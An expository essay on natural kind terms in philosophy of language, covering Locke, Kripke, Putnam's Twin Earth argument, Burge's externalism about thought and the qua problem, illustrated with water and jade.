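# Natural kind terms and hidden microstructure: jade, water and Twin Earth

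## What are natural kind terms, and what did hidden structure put in doubt?

Natural kind terms are words such as "water", "gold" and "tiger", which speakers use for groupings that they take to exist in nature and not merely by convention. People used most of these words long before anyone knew the microstructure of the things they named, meaning what those things are made of and how the parts fit together at a scale the senses can't detect. Chemists later found that water is a single compound, H2O, but that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite (which contains sodium and aluminium) and nephrite (which contains calcium, magnesium and iron). People had used one word for both because their textures are so alike.

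Discoveries of this sort raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The reference question is what the word applied to before the discovery. When a sailor in 1700 asked for water, was his word true only of H2O, or of any liquid that looked and tasted the same and quenched thirst? The nature question is what being water, or being jade, consists in. It concerns the stuff rather than the word, so its answer, if it has one, would have been the same had nobody ever spoken. The revision question is the practical one of what the word should cover from now on, and what should happen to the price, the law or the attachment that went with it.

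Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can hold that "jade" was always true of both minerals and still want dealers to sell them under separate names. Someone can also be certain that being water consists in being H2O, yet doubt that the word "water" was already that exact when used by a sailor who had never heard of hydrogen.

### Kinds, and words for kinds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), to call a kind natural is to claim that it reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people doing the sorting. Grouping all samples of zinc together is natural, while grouping Trajan's Column with the number two and Julius Caesar is arbitrary. "Culinary vegetables" falls in between, since cooks have good reasons for the grouping but it reflects their own interests. Natural kinds matter to science chiefly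 because they support inference. A chemist can expect what she learns from one piece of zinc to hold for the next. A shared property is not enough to support such inference, since white things share a colour but little else follows from it. People who took jade for a single mineral were mistaken about kinds, because it is in fact two.

If jade is not a natural kind, is "jade" a natural kind term? Wikforss, in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?*, finds no use of the label "natural kind term" before the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke wrote on the subject in the 1970s. In Putnam's 1970 account, a person who calls something a lemon indicates that it probably has certain features, such as a yellow peel, and that a nature it shares with other lemons probably explains these features. Science has to find out what that nature is.

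Wikforss distinguishes two ways of deciding which words are natural kind terms. The first goes by what speakers intend, so "jade" can qualify even though the intention failed. The risk is that a word meant to name something with a hidden unity names nothing if there is no such unity. The philosopher Scott Soames finds this result harsh, since speakers plainly conveyed a good deal of information with such words. The second goes by whether the intention succeeded. On this view, "jade" was never a natural kind term, whatever its users thought, and nobody could have known which words were until chemistry was well advanced. Going by intention suits jade better, because it lets one ask what happened to the word when the attempt failed.

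### Extension, intension and Locke's two essences

The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of. Putnam (1975) gives a stock example in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. Suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but they obviously differ in meaning. Philosophers call the part that differs the intension, which is roughly the concept that goes with the phrase. Putnam warns that even extension, the clearer of the two notions, is an idealisation. A mathematical set either has a thing as a member or does not, whereas "tree" has borderline cases, and the line between clear and borderline cases is itself blurred.

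The heart and kidney example shows that two expressions can share an extension and differ in intension. Most philosophers took it as obvious, however, that expressions with the same intension must have the same extension. Putnam remarks that nobody had offered an argument for this. If the concept that speakers had in 1700 fixed the extension of "water", and the concept contained only the look, taste and use of the stuff, then anything with that look, taste and use was water, and chemists could not show otherwise. Putnam attacks this assumption with his Twin Earth story, about a planet whose lakes hold a different liquid that passes for water.

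John Locke saw the difficulty in 1690, before chemistry made it pressing. He distinguished two meanings of "essence". The nominal essence of gold is the complex idea that people attach to the word, such as the idea of a yellow, malleable, fusible body of a certain weight. The real essence is the constitution of gold's imperceptible parts, on which those qualities depend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, Locke held that we have no ideas of real essences, and that our words for kinds therefore refer to nominal ones. He accepted the awkward consequence that a body with every quality of gold except malleability is gold only to speakers whose idea of gold leaves malleability out.

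Locke could accept that nature has its own divisions. *Natural Kinds* interprets him as thinking that kinds with a shared microstructure might well exist but that science could do little more than guess at them, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this interpretation as debatable. *The Univocity of Real Essence in Locke* goes further, arguing that he objected only to the presumption that our names sort things by their real essences, not to real essences themselves. On this reading, everyday kind concepts often work like the higher ranks of a biological classification, grouping things that a knowledge of real essences would divide. Locke would then have expected cases like jade. Water is harder for him to explain, because chemists did reach the insensible parts, and ordinary speakers now defer to them about what counts as water. A follower of Locke has to say that the word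 changed its meaning when people added H2O to their idea of water. That sounds wrong to anyone who thinks the chemists discovered something about what we had been calling water all along.

### Descriptions and clusters

Locke's position is an early form of descriptivism, the view that a word applies to whatever fits a description its users associate with it. In the single-description version, the description is a definition, and a thing must meet every part of it. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) finds this approach in John Stuart Mill, who defined "human being" by rationality, animality and certain bodily features, and in Kant, who thought one could know that gold is a yellow metal just by examining the concept. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell extended descriptivism to proper names, so that "Aristotle" might be short for "the teacher of Alexander the Great".

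Definitions of this kind face simple counterexamples. A dictionary describes the tiger as a large four-footed cat with dark stripes on tawny yellow. The philosopher Paul Ziff pointed out that if having four feet were part of the meaning, "three-legged tiger" would be a contradiction, and it plainly is not. The cluster form of descriptivism, which Kripke associates with Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Searle, avoids this problem. On this view, speakers attach a family of descriptions to the word, and a thing needs to satisfy only enough of them, or most. A three-legged tiger still counts as a tiger because of its stripes and build.

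Kripke adds a distinction that applies to both forms. A description may give the meaning of a word, or it may only fix the reference, picking the thing out without being part of what the word means. In his example, someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. The stick picks out a length, but "one metre" does not mean "the length of that stick", because we can sensibly say that the stick would not have been a metre long if someone had heated it. In the same way, the look and taste of water might have led people to it without being part of what it is to be water.

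### Samples and chains

Kripke rejects descriptivism for most names and kind words, mainly because speakers can refer to a thing even when they know too little to single it out or are wrong about it. He offers instead what he calls a better picture, not a theory. In this picture, a word is introduced by a baptism, in which someone picks out a sample and uses the word for the kind it belongs to. Gold, for example, is the substance of those items, or at least of almost all of them. The word then passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he learned it from, and can then talk about gold without ever having seen any. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. The word's actual history determines what it refers to, whatever anyone believes about that history.

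The "almost all" allows for a few pieces of iron pyrites in the sample, which people will later throw out as fool's gold while the word goes on as before. If the sample turns out to be thoroughly mixed, Kripke thinks that reactions can vary. Sometimes people will declare that there are two kinds of gold, and sometimes they will drop the word, though he doesn't claim that these are the only possibilities. He also admits that the baptism is artificial, since different people may have found gold independently and nobody can say which pieces made up the original sample. This hardly matters for gold, but it could matter a good deal for a word like "jade", because what the word refers to may depend on which stones were in the sample.

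### Necessary, and found by experiment

A rigid designator is an expression that designates the same thing in every possible situation in which it designates anything. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the US President in 1970" is not. If Hubert Humphrey had won the 1968 election, the description would have designated Humphrey, while our name "Nixon" would still designate Nixon, who lost. Kripke and Putnam both hold that "water" is rigid too, meaning that it names the substance we actually have even when we talk about how things might have been. Its extension can still vary between possible situations, since there might have been more or less water.

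Extending rigidity from names of people to terms for substances is not straightforward. Wikforss reports Soames's objection that "chair" and "philosopher" also pick out the same property in every possible situation, so rigidity in this sense does not set natural kind terms apart. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants natural kind terms to form a special semantic class, but it does not affect the argument for which Kripke needs rigidity. Everything is necessarily identical with itself. If x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y, including being necessarily identical with x. So if x is y, x is necessarily y. A true identity statement with a rigid designator on each side is therefore true in every possible situation. On Kripke's view, "water" and "H2O" are both rigid, and chemists found that water is H2O, so water could not have been anything else.

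The conclusion is necessary, but nobody could have reached it by reasoning alone, because one of its premises is a laboratory finding. Philosophers had commonly assumed that the necessary truths were the same as the truths knowable without experience. Kripke distinguishes necessity, which concerns whether the world could have been otherwise, from the question of how someone could come to know a truth.

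It still seems that water might have turned out to be something else. Kripke replies that we are really imagining a different possibility, in which people with exactly our evidence, seeing and tasting just what we do, have a liquid of another composition in front of them. That could have happened, but the liquid would have been a "fool's water" rather than water.

Kripke separates the logic of his argument from its claims about language. The steps about identity hold whatever English is like, while the rigidity of ordinary names depends on our intuitions about how to describe imagined cases. In discussing gold, he adds a condition: properties such as the atomic number are necessary if they form the basis of what the substance is. The argument therefore assumes an answer to the nature question. Someone who doubts that being water consists in being H2O can accept the logic and still reject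 the conclusion.

### What each view implies for water and for jade

On a microstructure view, a word such as "water" applies to whatever shares the hidden structure of the samples. On a surface view, it applies to whatever has the right surface properties, the features of appearance, feel and use by which people ordinarily recognise the stuff. The two views agree about almost all ordinary water but disagree about look-alikes. If a sailor in 1700 called a liquid "water" because he could not tell it from water, but it had a different composition, he would be right on the surface view and wrong on the microstructure view, even though he had no way of finding out. The views also disagree about strange forms of the same substance. Kripke mentions polywater, an alleged Soviet discovery with none of the usual marks of water. On his view it would be water if it really was the same substance, but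 on a surface view it would not.

Casual usage does not settle the choice between them. Putnam grants that people may call the look-alike "water" when they are using it as water, but he holds that the word's predominant sense depends on structure.

On the surface view, both minerals were always jade, and any other stone with the same toughness, colour and lustre would be jade too. The chemists' discovery did not change the word's extension. The microstructure view gives no single answer, because the samples had two structures. Perhaps only one of the minerals was ever jade and the other was an undetected lookalike, perhaps there are two kinds of jade, or perhaps the word named no kind and people would do better without it.

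On Putnam's own view, a hidden structure decides membership in a kind when the samples share one, and surface features decide it otherwise. He compares diseases, some of which, like tuberculosis, turned out to have a common cause, while others turned out to be only a cluster of symptoms. He counts both jadeite and nephrite as jade, and adds that if H2O and its look-alike had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. The surface view agrees about jadeite and nephrite, but the two views would differ over a third mineral that looks, feels and carves like jade but has neither structure. The surface view would count it as jade at once. If "jade" names two structures, the third mineral is not jade, at least until so many other such minerals have been found that structure stops mattering. Putnam does not say how many that would take.

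## What does the Twin Earth story show?

Twin Earth is Putnam's counterexample to the idea that what a speaker has in mind determines what his words apply to. He first published a short version in *Meaning and Reference* (1973), then a much longer essay in 1975. He concedes more in these papers than most retellings suggest.

### Two assumptions that cannot both hold

Putnam starts from two assumptions that philosophers had long made together. One is that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning, in the sense of its intension, determines its extension.

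Putnam takes "psychological state" in a narrow sense, in which a state requires nothing to exist except the person who is in it. Two people can therefore share a narrow state however much their surroundings differ. Ordinary jealousy is not narrow, because a man cannot be jealous of a rival unless the rival exists.

Together, the assumptions imply that a speaker's narrow state determines the extension of "water" as he uses it, because the narrow state determines which intension he attaches to the word and the intension determines the extension. Two speakers in the same narrow state could therefore never differ in what their words are true of. Frege had argued that meanings are abstract objects and not ideas in anyone's mind, but Putnam thinks this makes no difference, because a speaker still has to grasp the abstract object, and grasping it is a psychological act. A single pair of speakers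 in the same narrow state whose words differ in extension would show that at least one of the assumptions is false.

### Two Oscars in 1750

Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like Earth, where some of the people speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and is called "water" is not H2O. It has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures it is indistinguishable from water.

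In 1750 nobody on either planet knows what the local liquid is made of. Putnam picks a typical English speaker on Earth, Oscar, and a counterpart on Twin Earth who has all the same beliefs about the stuff he calls "water". The two may match in their feelings and their inner monologue as well. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In 1750 the two Oscars are in the same narrow psychological state.
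2. Among modern speakers, "water" is true only of H2O on Earth and only of XYZ on Twin Earth.
3. The word's extension did not change on either planet between 1750 and modern times.
4. So the Oscars' words already differed in extension in 1750, and their shared psychological state did not fix what those words were true of.

To support the claim about modern speakers, Putnam imagines a spaceship from Earth visiting Twin Earth. The crew at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. A crew travelling the other way would report that on Earth it means H2O. The claim that the extension never changed is harder to defend, because someone could agree with both crews and still think that the word had a broader extension in 1750.

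If the argument works, we must give up one of the assumptions, and Putnam considers both options. It is natural to say that everyone uses "I" with the same meaning, though it refers to a different person depending on who says it. One could treat "water" the same way, so that its meaning is in the head but doesn't determine its extension. Putnam thinks this gives the wrong result. Suppose people on Twin Earth came to pronounce "water" as "quaxel". Changing how a word sounds doesn't change what it means, so on this view "quaxel" and our "water" would mean the same while naming different liquids. By the same reasoning, "elm" as used by someone who can't tell elms from beeches would mean the same as someone else's "beech". Putnam therefore counts any difference in extension as a difference in meaning for words of this sort, and concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head". This is semantic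 externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker.

### Pointing and the same-liquid relation

Putnam explains why the extension of "water" stayed the same while people's knowledge of chemistry changed by looking at how people teach such words. Someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. The learner is supposed to apply the word to anything that is the same liquid as the sample. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, which may take a great deal of work to answer, and later work can overturn the answer. So an Earth speaker in 1750 who called a bucket of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, even though he was applying the right standard. He would have believed that it was the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan, and a century later his successors would have known that it was not.

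Putnam states the standard precisely by comparing two readings of the lesson, using W for any possible world:

- For every W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in W.
- For every W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in the actual world.

If the lesson had the meaning on the first line, water would be XYZ in a world where the glass held XYZ. Putnam holds that teachers intend the meaning on the second line, which ties the word to the liquid actually in the glass. Kripke also treats "water" as rigid in this way. But the Twin Earth argument does not need other possible worlds, because Twin Earth is a planet in our own universe. Hacking (2007) points out in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same* that Putnam later gave up the claim that water is H2O in every possible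 world, and that he could still keep the Twin Earth argument.

The teacher assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what he and other speakers have called "water" on other occasions. If the glass contains gin, this assumption is false, and he does not want the pupil to call gin "water". Being the same liquid as the sample is therefore necessary and sufficient for being water only when the sample is normal. Otherwise, Putnam writes, one of a series of "fallback" conditions applies. He does not list them in order, but one is his rule that surface properties determine membership when the samples have no important structure in common.

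### Whose interests decide what is the same?

Putnam wrote in 1975 that two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. Which properties are important depends on people's interests. Normally they are structural properties, such as what the stuff is ultimately made of and how the parts combine to produce its appearance. But in some conversations "water" means the chemically pure substance, while in others it means whatever is in Lake Michigan, impurities included. Sometimes even structure does not matter, so Putnam allows people to call XYZ "water" when they are using it as water.

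Hacking thinks this concern with interests separates Putnam from Kripke, who was concerned with essences. He gives the example of aqua regia, a mixture of one part nitric acid with three or four parts hydrochloric acid. Alchemists prized it for centuries because it dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. For them, another batch was the same liquid if it dissolved gold, even if the proportions differed a little. Putnam similarly writes in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours depends on why he is translating, although a dictionary-maker should record the difference in extension as a difference in meaning.

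These concessions make the argument more plausible but also easier to resist. People in 1750 wanted water for drinking, washing and putting out fires, and XYZ would have worked for all of these. If their interests decide which properties are important, one might expect XYZ to count as the same liquid. Putnam's argument therefore requires that they were also interested in what the liquid was made of, and that this interest governed their ordinary use of the word. They could have had this interest even with a false theory of matter, since Putnam counts earth, air, fire and water among the ingredients they might have had in mind.

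Putnam says that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, and explorers who found XYZ on Twin Earth would have reported that the liquid there was the XYZ kind. This fits his main conclusion, since a third Oscar living on the mixed Earth could share the narrow state of the other two, yet his word "water" would be true of both liquids. But it is hard to say how much XYZ this would take, because Putnam also holds that a local liquid that passes for water but differs in structure from the rest of the local supply isn't water. On his view, a single pond of XYZ on Earth wouldn't be water and oceans of it would be a second kind of water, but he gives no rule for the amounts in between.

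### From words to thoughts

Putnam allows the two Oscars to have exactly the same thoughts, even though their words differ in meaning. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that this is a mistake. In Burge's *Other Bodies* (1982), the twins are called Adam and Adam-te. Scientists on each planet know the composition of the local liquid, but neither twin does. Burge calls the Twin Earth liquid "twater". Both twins say that they hope there is some water within twenty miles. Burge concludes that their hopes are different, because Adam hopes for water and Adam-te hopes for twater.

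He contrasts this with a simpler case, in which Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If an identical-looking apple with a rotten core had been in front of him instead, his belief would have been false, but he would have been thinking the same thing about a different apple. One might hope to say likewise that Adam and Adam-te think the same thing about different liquids. Putnam encourages this when he calls "water" indexical, meaning that what it picks out depends on the speaker's situation, as with "here" or "I". In his summary, water is whatever is suitably similar to the water around here.

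Burge replies that "water" does not behave like "here". If it meant "the same liquid as the stuff called 'water' around here", an English speaker who landed on Twin Earth and said that water flowed in a nearby stream would be right, because "here" would pick out Twin Earth, but by Putnam's own account she would be wrong. The objection works against Putnam's summary about "here", but not against his more careful formula, which ties the word to the sample used in teaching it.

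Burge gives two positive arguments that the twins' thoughts differ. The first concerns how people acquire concepts. Adam-te has never come across water, has never met anyone who has, and speaks a language with no word that translates as "water", so it would be a mystery how he came to have the concept. Theorising can sometimes make up for a lack of contact, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lists it among the ways that, for Burge, someone could come to think about a kind. A Twin Earth chemist who worked out that hydrogen and oxygen could combine might therefore have the concept, but Adam-te has done nothing like that. The second concerns truth. If Adam-te's beliefs were about water, most of his everyday ones would be false, since there is no water in his rivers or his taps. Yet he formed them just as Adam formed his, and they serve him just as well.

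Some of the differences do not depend on pointing at anything. Suppose a prankster tells each twin that "water lacks oxygen", and each believes it. Adam's belief is false, but Adam-te's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen. Burge concludes that a description of a person's body, behaviour and experiences is not enough to determine what that person thinks. In an earlier argument, presented in course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library, he kept the physical surroundings the same and varied only how other people use the word "arthritis". A patient misapplies the word. Burge then imagines a community where the standard use covers the patient's application, and argues that the same patient would have no thoughts about arthritis there.

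### Can the twin be an exact copy?

Human bodies consist largely of water, so a man on a planet without H2O cannot match Oscar molecule for molecule, though many retellings stipulate that he does. Putnam says that the reader may imagine an exact copy but that his stories do not depend on it. He needs only for the two men to share a psychological state. A critic could still insist that brains with different chemistry must be in different states.

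Burge accepts that exact physical identity is implausible for water and changes the example. Putnam had already imagined that people on Twin Earth make their pots and pans of molybdenum and call it "aluminium", and that only a metallurgist could tell the two metals apart. A twin's saucepan can differ from ours without any difference in his body. This version is weaker in one respect, because metallurgists on both planets can easily distinguish the metals, whereas nobody in 1750 could have distinguished the liquids. A material that no one could analyse in 1750 and that people do not ordinarily swallow, such as a carver's green stone, would avoid both problems. The objection therefore rules out one popular version of the story but does not defeat the argument.

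### Do the twins share one word for both liquids?

A more serious objection, from D. H. Mellor, Eddy Zemach and Tim Crane, is that the twins share a single word that covers both liquids. If "water" was true of both H2O and XYZ in 1750, the word had the same extension for both Oscars, who were also in the same psychological state, so Putnam has no counterexample. John Searle makes a related argument that once chemists had found that our water is H2O, speakers could either restrict the word to H2O or go on using it for anything with the familiar properties. He finds the second option more plausible for Twin Earth, because under the first, ice cream made there with XYZ would not be ice cream.

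Burge does not argue that XYZ isn't water, because he finds that claim more obvious than any argument for it. But he warns that anyone who says XYZ is water will have to say something similar about other substances, such as aluminium and helium, which he thinks is completely implausible. This is a good reply for "helium", which scientists introduced as a word for an element, but it is weaker for "water", a word people used for thousands of years before anyone had the modern idea of an element.

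The disagreement is about what speakers were trying to do with the word. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* shows this by listing what the thought experiment requires. Speakers must intend "water" to name a natural kind, since otherwise the difference between the liquids has no bearing on its meaning. The twins must also have no views about the chemical composition of the liquids around them. Both conditions can hold, because someone can intend to name a kind without knowing what distinguishes it. But the second makes it harder to find evidence that the first is met.

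Putnam's best evidence comes from an imagined meeting with Archimedes, who is shown a piece of metal that passes every ancient Greek test for gold but fails modern ones. In some experiments the metal must behave differently from other pieces the Greeks called gold, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have begun to doubt that it was gold after watching a few of these experiments, and would have agreed that it wasn't once he heard about its structure. If so, the ancient Greeks already intended to go by more than appearance when they called something gold.

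That is plausible for gold, since anyone who buys it has reason to fear a fake. Someone who wants a drink has less reason to care about hidden differences. Archimedes' agreement might also have been a new decision about how to use the word rather than a discovery of what it had always meant. Intuitions about such cases differ, and researchers have tested them in experiments. Putnam's argument is therefore stronger for words whose users already distinguished the real thing from things that merely passed for it.

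In *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, Jacquette (2016) appeals to speakers' intentions to defend the view that the twins share the word "water". He argues that if each twin intends only the liquid he can see and taste, they intend the same thing and so agree in reference. He accuses Putnam of a logical mistake, because someone can think about water without thinking about H2O, even though water is H2O. But Putnam's claim is about words. If "water" is true of this liquid, and this liquid is H2O, then "water" is true of H2O, whatever the speaker thinks. Burge avoids the mistake too, since he insists that a thought about water need not be a thought about H2O. Jacquette also asks why one natural kind could not have different compositions in different places. Putnam's treatment of jade partly answers this, since people called both minerals "jade", whereas XYZ was never in Earth's supply of water.

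A recent paper, *'Water' and 'Water'*, objects that Putnam assumes the twins utter the same word, and argues that no good theory of what makes two utterances the same word supports this assumption. Sameness of meaning cannot make the two utterances the same word, since Putnam concludes that their meanings differ. Nor can sameness of sound, because a man with a cold pronounces a word differently but still utters the same word. And if the twins utter different words, it is unsurprising that the words differ in meaning. But Putnam's argument does not need a shared word. The Oscars are in the same narrow state, yet what each says is true of a different liquid. If that is because they use different words, then their narrow state does not determine which word they use either.

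### What do the twins have in common?

Some philosophers accept that ordinary thoughts depend on the surroundings but hold that the twins also share narrow content, which depends only on what a person is like on the inside. Everyday content, which can differ between twins, is called broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains that philosophers felt the need to define narrow content and argue for it only because arguments like Putnam's had convinced many of them that most ordinary content is broad.

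Narrow content is attractive mainly because it helps to explain behaviour. When Oscar and his twin are thirsty, both walk to the well, and it is natural to think they do so for the same reason. The content they share is harder to state, because ordinary language has no sentence for it. "There is water in the well" reports Oscar's thought but not his twin's. One proposal treats narrow content as a rule that gives an extension for each environment, H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth.

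Burge allows that studying only what is inside the individual may be a reasonable way to explain behaviour. But he thinks it hopelessly oversimplified as an account of what we ordinarily mean by beliefs and thoughts, and he doubts that such a theory could treat mental states as being about anything. A defender of narrow content can answer that the rule connects the state to the world once someone specifies the environment. The defender then concedes Putnam's main point, because the rule alone does not determine an extension. This is the option Putnam rejected, of keeping meaning in the head and giving up the claim that it determines extension. Putnam and the defenders can agree that Oscar's word was true of H2O and his twin's of XYZ, and still disagree about which part of the story should be called "meaning".

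## How can pointing at a sample pick out one kind among many?

On Putnam's account, a teacher points at a glass and tells the pupil to call something "water" if it is the same liquid as this. But the contents of the glass belong to many kinds at once, including H2O, liquids, hydrogen compounds and drinks. They are also a mixture of isotopic forms, since a few of the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Pointing at the glass doesn't single out any one of these kinds. Philosophers use the term "qua problem", from the Latin word for "as", for the difficulty of saying whether the teacher named the stuff as H2O, as a liquid or as a drink. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, traces the label to Kim Sterelny in 1983.

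Which other samples count as the same kind depends on which candidate kind is meant. Ice is the same kind of thing as the contents of the glass if the kind is H2O, but not if the kind is liquids. Petrol is the same kind if the kind is liquids, and XYZ is the same kind if the kind is drinks. Heavy water, in which nearly all the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, is the same kind if the kind is H2O, but not if it is a particular isotopic mixture. The word's extension is everything in the same class as the sample under a given way of classifying things. Pointing picks out the sample but not the way of classifying, and until that is fixed, "the same kind as this" has no definite meaning.

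Pointing at more samples can rule out kinds that are too narrow, but not kinds that are too broad. If the teacher also points at rain and at a river, he rules out kinds that don't include them, such as the exact isotopic mixture in the glass. The broader kind "hydrogen compound" remains a candidate, because every sample of H2O belongs to it. Saying "this liquid" instead of "this" removes a few candidates, but for Putnam the choice among the rest depends on people's interests.

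Causal theorists cannot simply appeal to the teacher's intention to name the substance, because they want to explain how words and thoughts come to be about things, and that intention is already about the substance. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) makes a similar complaint about the externalism that psychologists took over from philosophy: externalists denied that the properties a person has in mind settle what a kind word applies to, but they did not explain what about a mind makes it think of one natural kind rather than another.

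### Adding a rough description

Michael Devitt and Sterelny proposed a hybrid theory in 1987 that keeps Kripke's baptism and his chain of speakers. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), later "groundings", in which people again apply the word to the thing itself, probably help to fix the reference too. Devitt and Sterelny add a description only when the reference is being fixed, because the namer must think of whatever is causing his experience under some general heading, such as "animal" or "material object". The chain stays purely causal, so someone who learns the word from others need not know the right heading. As Jutronić notes, people who thought whales were fish still referred to whales.

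Suppose the person who names water thinks of it as a substance. This rules out drinks, which people group by use, and liquids, since ice is the same substance in another state. But it does not determine whether heavy water and ordinary water are one substance or two. The namer could settle this by thinking of a substance as something with a certain chemical composition, whatever its isotopes, but nobody in 1700 could have thought that. The description has to be rough enough for a namer who knows no chemistry to have it, so it fits more than one kind.

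The description can also be false. Putnam imagined that cats might turn out to be robots, and he and Kripke both thought we would then say that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats. But if the namer had to think of cats as animals, the naming would have failed in that case, and "cat" would never have referred to anything. Devitt and Sterelny could choose a description that is less likely to be false, such as "thing that moves about by itself", but such descriptions rule out fewer kinds.

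If naming cats requires the concept of an animal, something must also explain how "animal" came to refer to animals. Explaining that with another description threatens a regress, because the new description would need explaining too. Children usually learn "dog" before "animal", so it is unlikely that the general word always comes first. Devitt and Sterelny hope to stop the regress by appealing to perception. They suggest that a naming picks out rabbits rather than mammals because it involves a perceptual state whose biological function is to represent rabbits. By 2002, Devitt was wondering whether the qua problem belonged more to psychology than to philosophy.

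### Samples, foils and a common cause

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher (2000) give the namers more to work with. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes their definition in full. It has three ingredients:

- a range of samples;
- a range of foils, which are things the community does not count as members of the kind;
- a list of properties that people can use to recognise the kind. Every sample has all of them, and every foil lacks at least one.

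The namers then guess that some inner constitution helps to cause each of these properties in each of the samples. If they are right, and none of the foils has this constitution, the word refers to everything that has it. For gold, the properties might include being malleable and ductile, and the inner constitution is having atomic number 79.

For water, the samples might be rain, river water and well water. The properties might be that it is clear and tasteless, quenches thirst and dissolves salt, and the foils might be olive oil, strong spirits and mercury. The word cannot pick out being liquid, because mercury is a liquid, or being a hydrogen compound, because oil and alcohol both contain hydrogen. Being a drink is ruled out because it is a use, not an inner constitution. H2O passes, since it helps to cause all the properties and none of the foils is H2O. This assumes that the spirits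 are pure alcohol, which distillers in 1700 could not guarantee. The method also works well with impure samples. The river may contain silt and the well may contain lime, but neither can be the common cause because neither is in all the samples.

Isotopes are harder to deal with. All the samples consist mostly of water with ordinary hydrogen, and none of the foils does. Stanford and Kitcher discuss a similar question about whether "gold" refers to the element or an isotope. One could argue that the hydrogen isotope in water makes no difference to the listed properties and so is not part of their cause. That is plausible for clearness but less so for quenching thirst, since heavy water is harmful in large amounts.

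On this account, a word's reference depends on the samples people have rejected, the foils, as well as those they have accepted. Suppose two villages draw water from the same river, but one has oil and spirits among its foils and the other has only mercury and sand. None of the second village's foils contains hydrogen, so "water" there may not single out H2O from other hydrogen compounds, even though the villagers use it for the same river. The definition also requires every sample to have the inner constitution, so if one sample were fool's gold, "gold" would fail to pick out gold, unless Stanford and Kitcher borrow Kripke's "almost all".

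### Doing without a description

Other philosophers think a speaker can pick out a kind without the description that hybrid theorists require. Richard Miller argued in 1992 that reference depends on an ability the speaker gains from encountering the sample. Someone who meets a kangaroo and names it becomes disposed to think "kangaroo" when he sees kangaroos, but not when he sees other marsupials or other tourist attractions. On his view, this is why the word refers to kangaroos. In the same way, a pupil who learns "water" from the glass will apply it to rain but not to petrol.

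Jutronić objects that people can refer to a kind without being able to recognise its members reliably. She also argues that Miller's test does not explain why one ability rather than another determines the reference, because the animal in front of the speaker is both a kangaroo and a marsupial. Twin Earth raises a further difficulty, because the pupil is just as disposed to say "water" when he sees XYZ. If all his dispositions count, the word covers both liquids and Putnam's argument fails. Miller's supporters can reply that an ability to recognise something depends on where one is. On Earth, where there was no XYZ, the pupil could tell H2O from everything else. This reply works only if the speaker's surroundings contain no look-alikes.

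A related approach picks out the kind that the speaker's experience carried information about. In Dan Ryder's 2004 theory of the brain, as Jutronić describes it, a cell in the cortex learns by finding features that go together. Manes, hooves and neighing go together because of what horses are, while the ability to move and a body within a certain range of sizes go together because of what animals are. A cell trained on the first group represents horses rather than animals. In the case of water, this theory favours H2O, because being H2O explains why water's familiar features go together.

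Karen Neander's 2017 theory is similar but may give the opposite result. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever its system has the function of responding to. On her account, when a frog snaps at a fly, its perceptual state may represent something small, dark and moving rather than a fly. By the same reasoning, a thirsty person's perception of water may represent something clear and wet, and XYZ is also clear and wet. Neander limits her theory to perception that does not involve concepts and accepts that explaining sophisticated thought is a further problem. Jutronić still considers this the most promising direction, but a good theory of what the eye detects could leave "water" referring to anything that looks and feels like water, which is the view Putnam rejected.

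Schloeder describes another purely causal proposal, on which the word refers to whatever property explains most of the features the speaker perceives and why they occur together. For water, this is its molecular structure. The proposal works only if the causes of a naming single out one property. Max Deutsch has defended the general idea that causes alone can fix reference, but Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that too many properties are causally relevant to any single naming, including the namer's own intentions. Choosing the property that explains most would leave fewer candidates, but defenders of the proposal would then have to say why explaining most should decide what a word refers to.

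### One mineral, then two

Suppose some carvers introduce the word "jade" by pointing at a heap of green pebbles, all of which are nephrite. On the hybrid theory, what the word refers to depends on how the carvers thought of the pebbles. If they thought of them as a kind of mineral, "jade" refers to nephrite, and jadeite is not jade. If they thought of them as a kind of carving stone, jadeite may be jade too, even though they have never seen any. The carvers had no reason to choose between these ways of thinking, and most of them probably never did.

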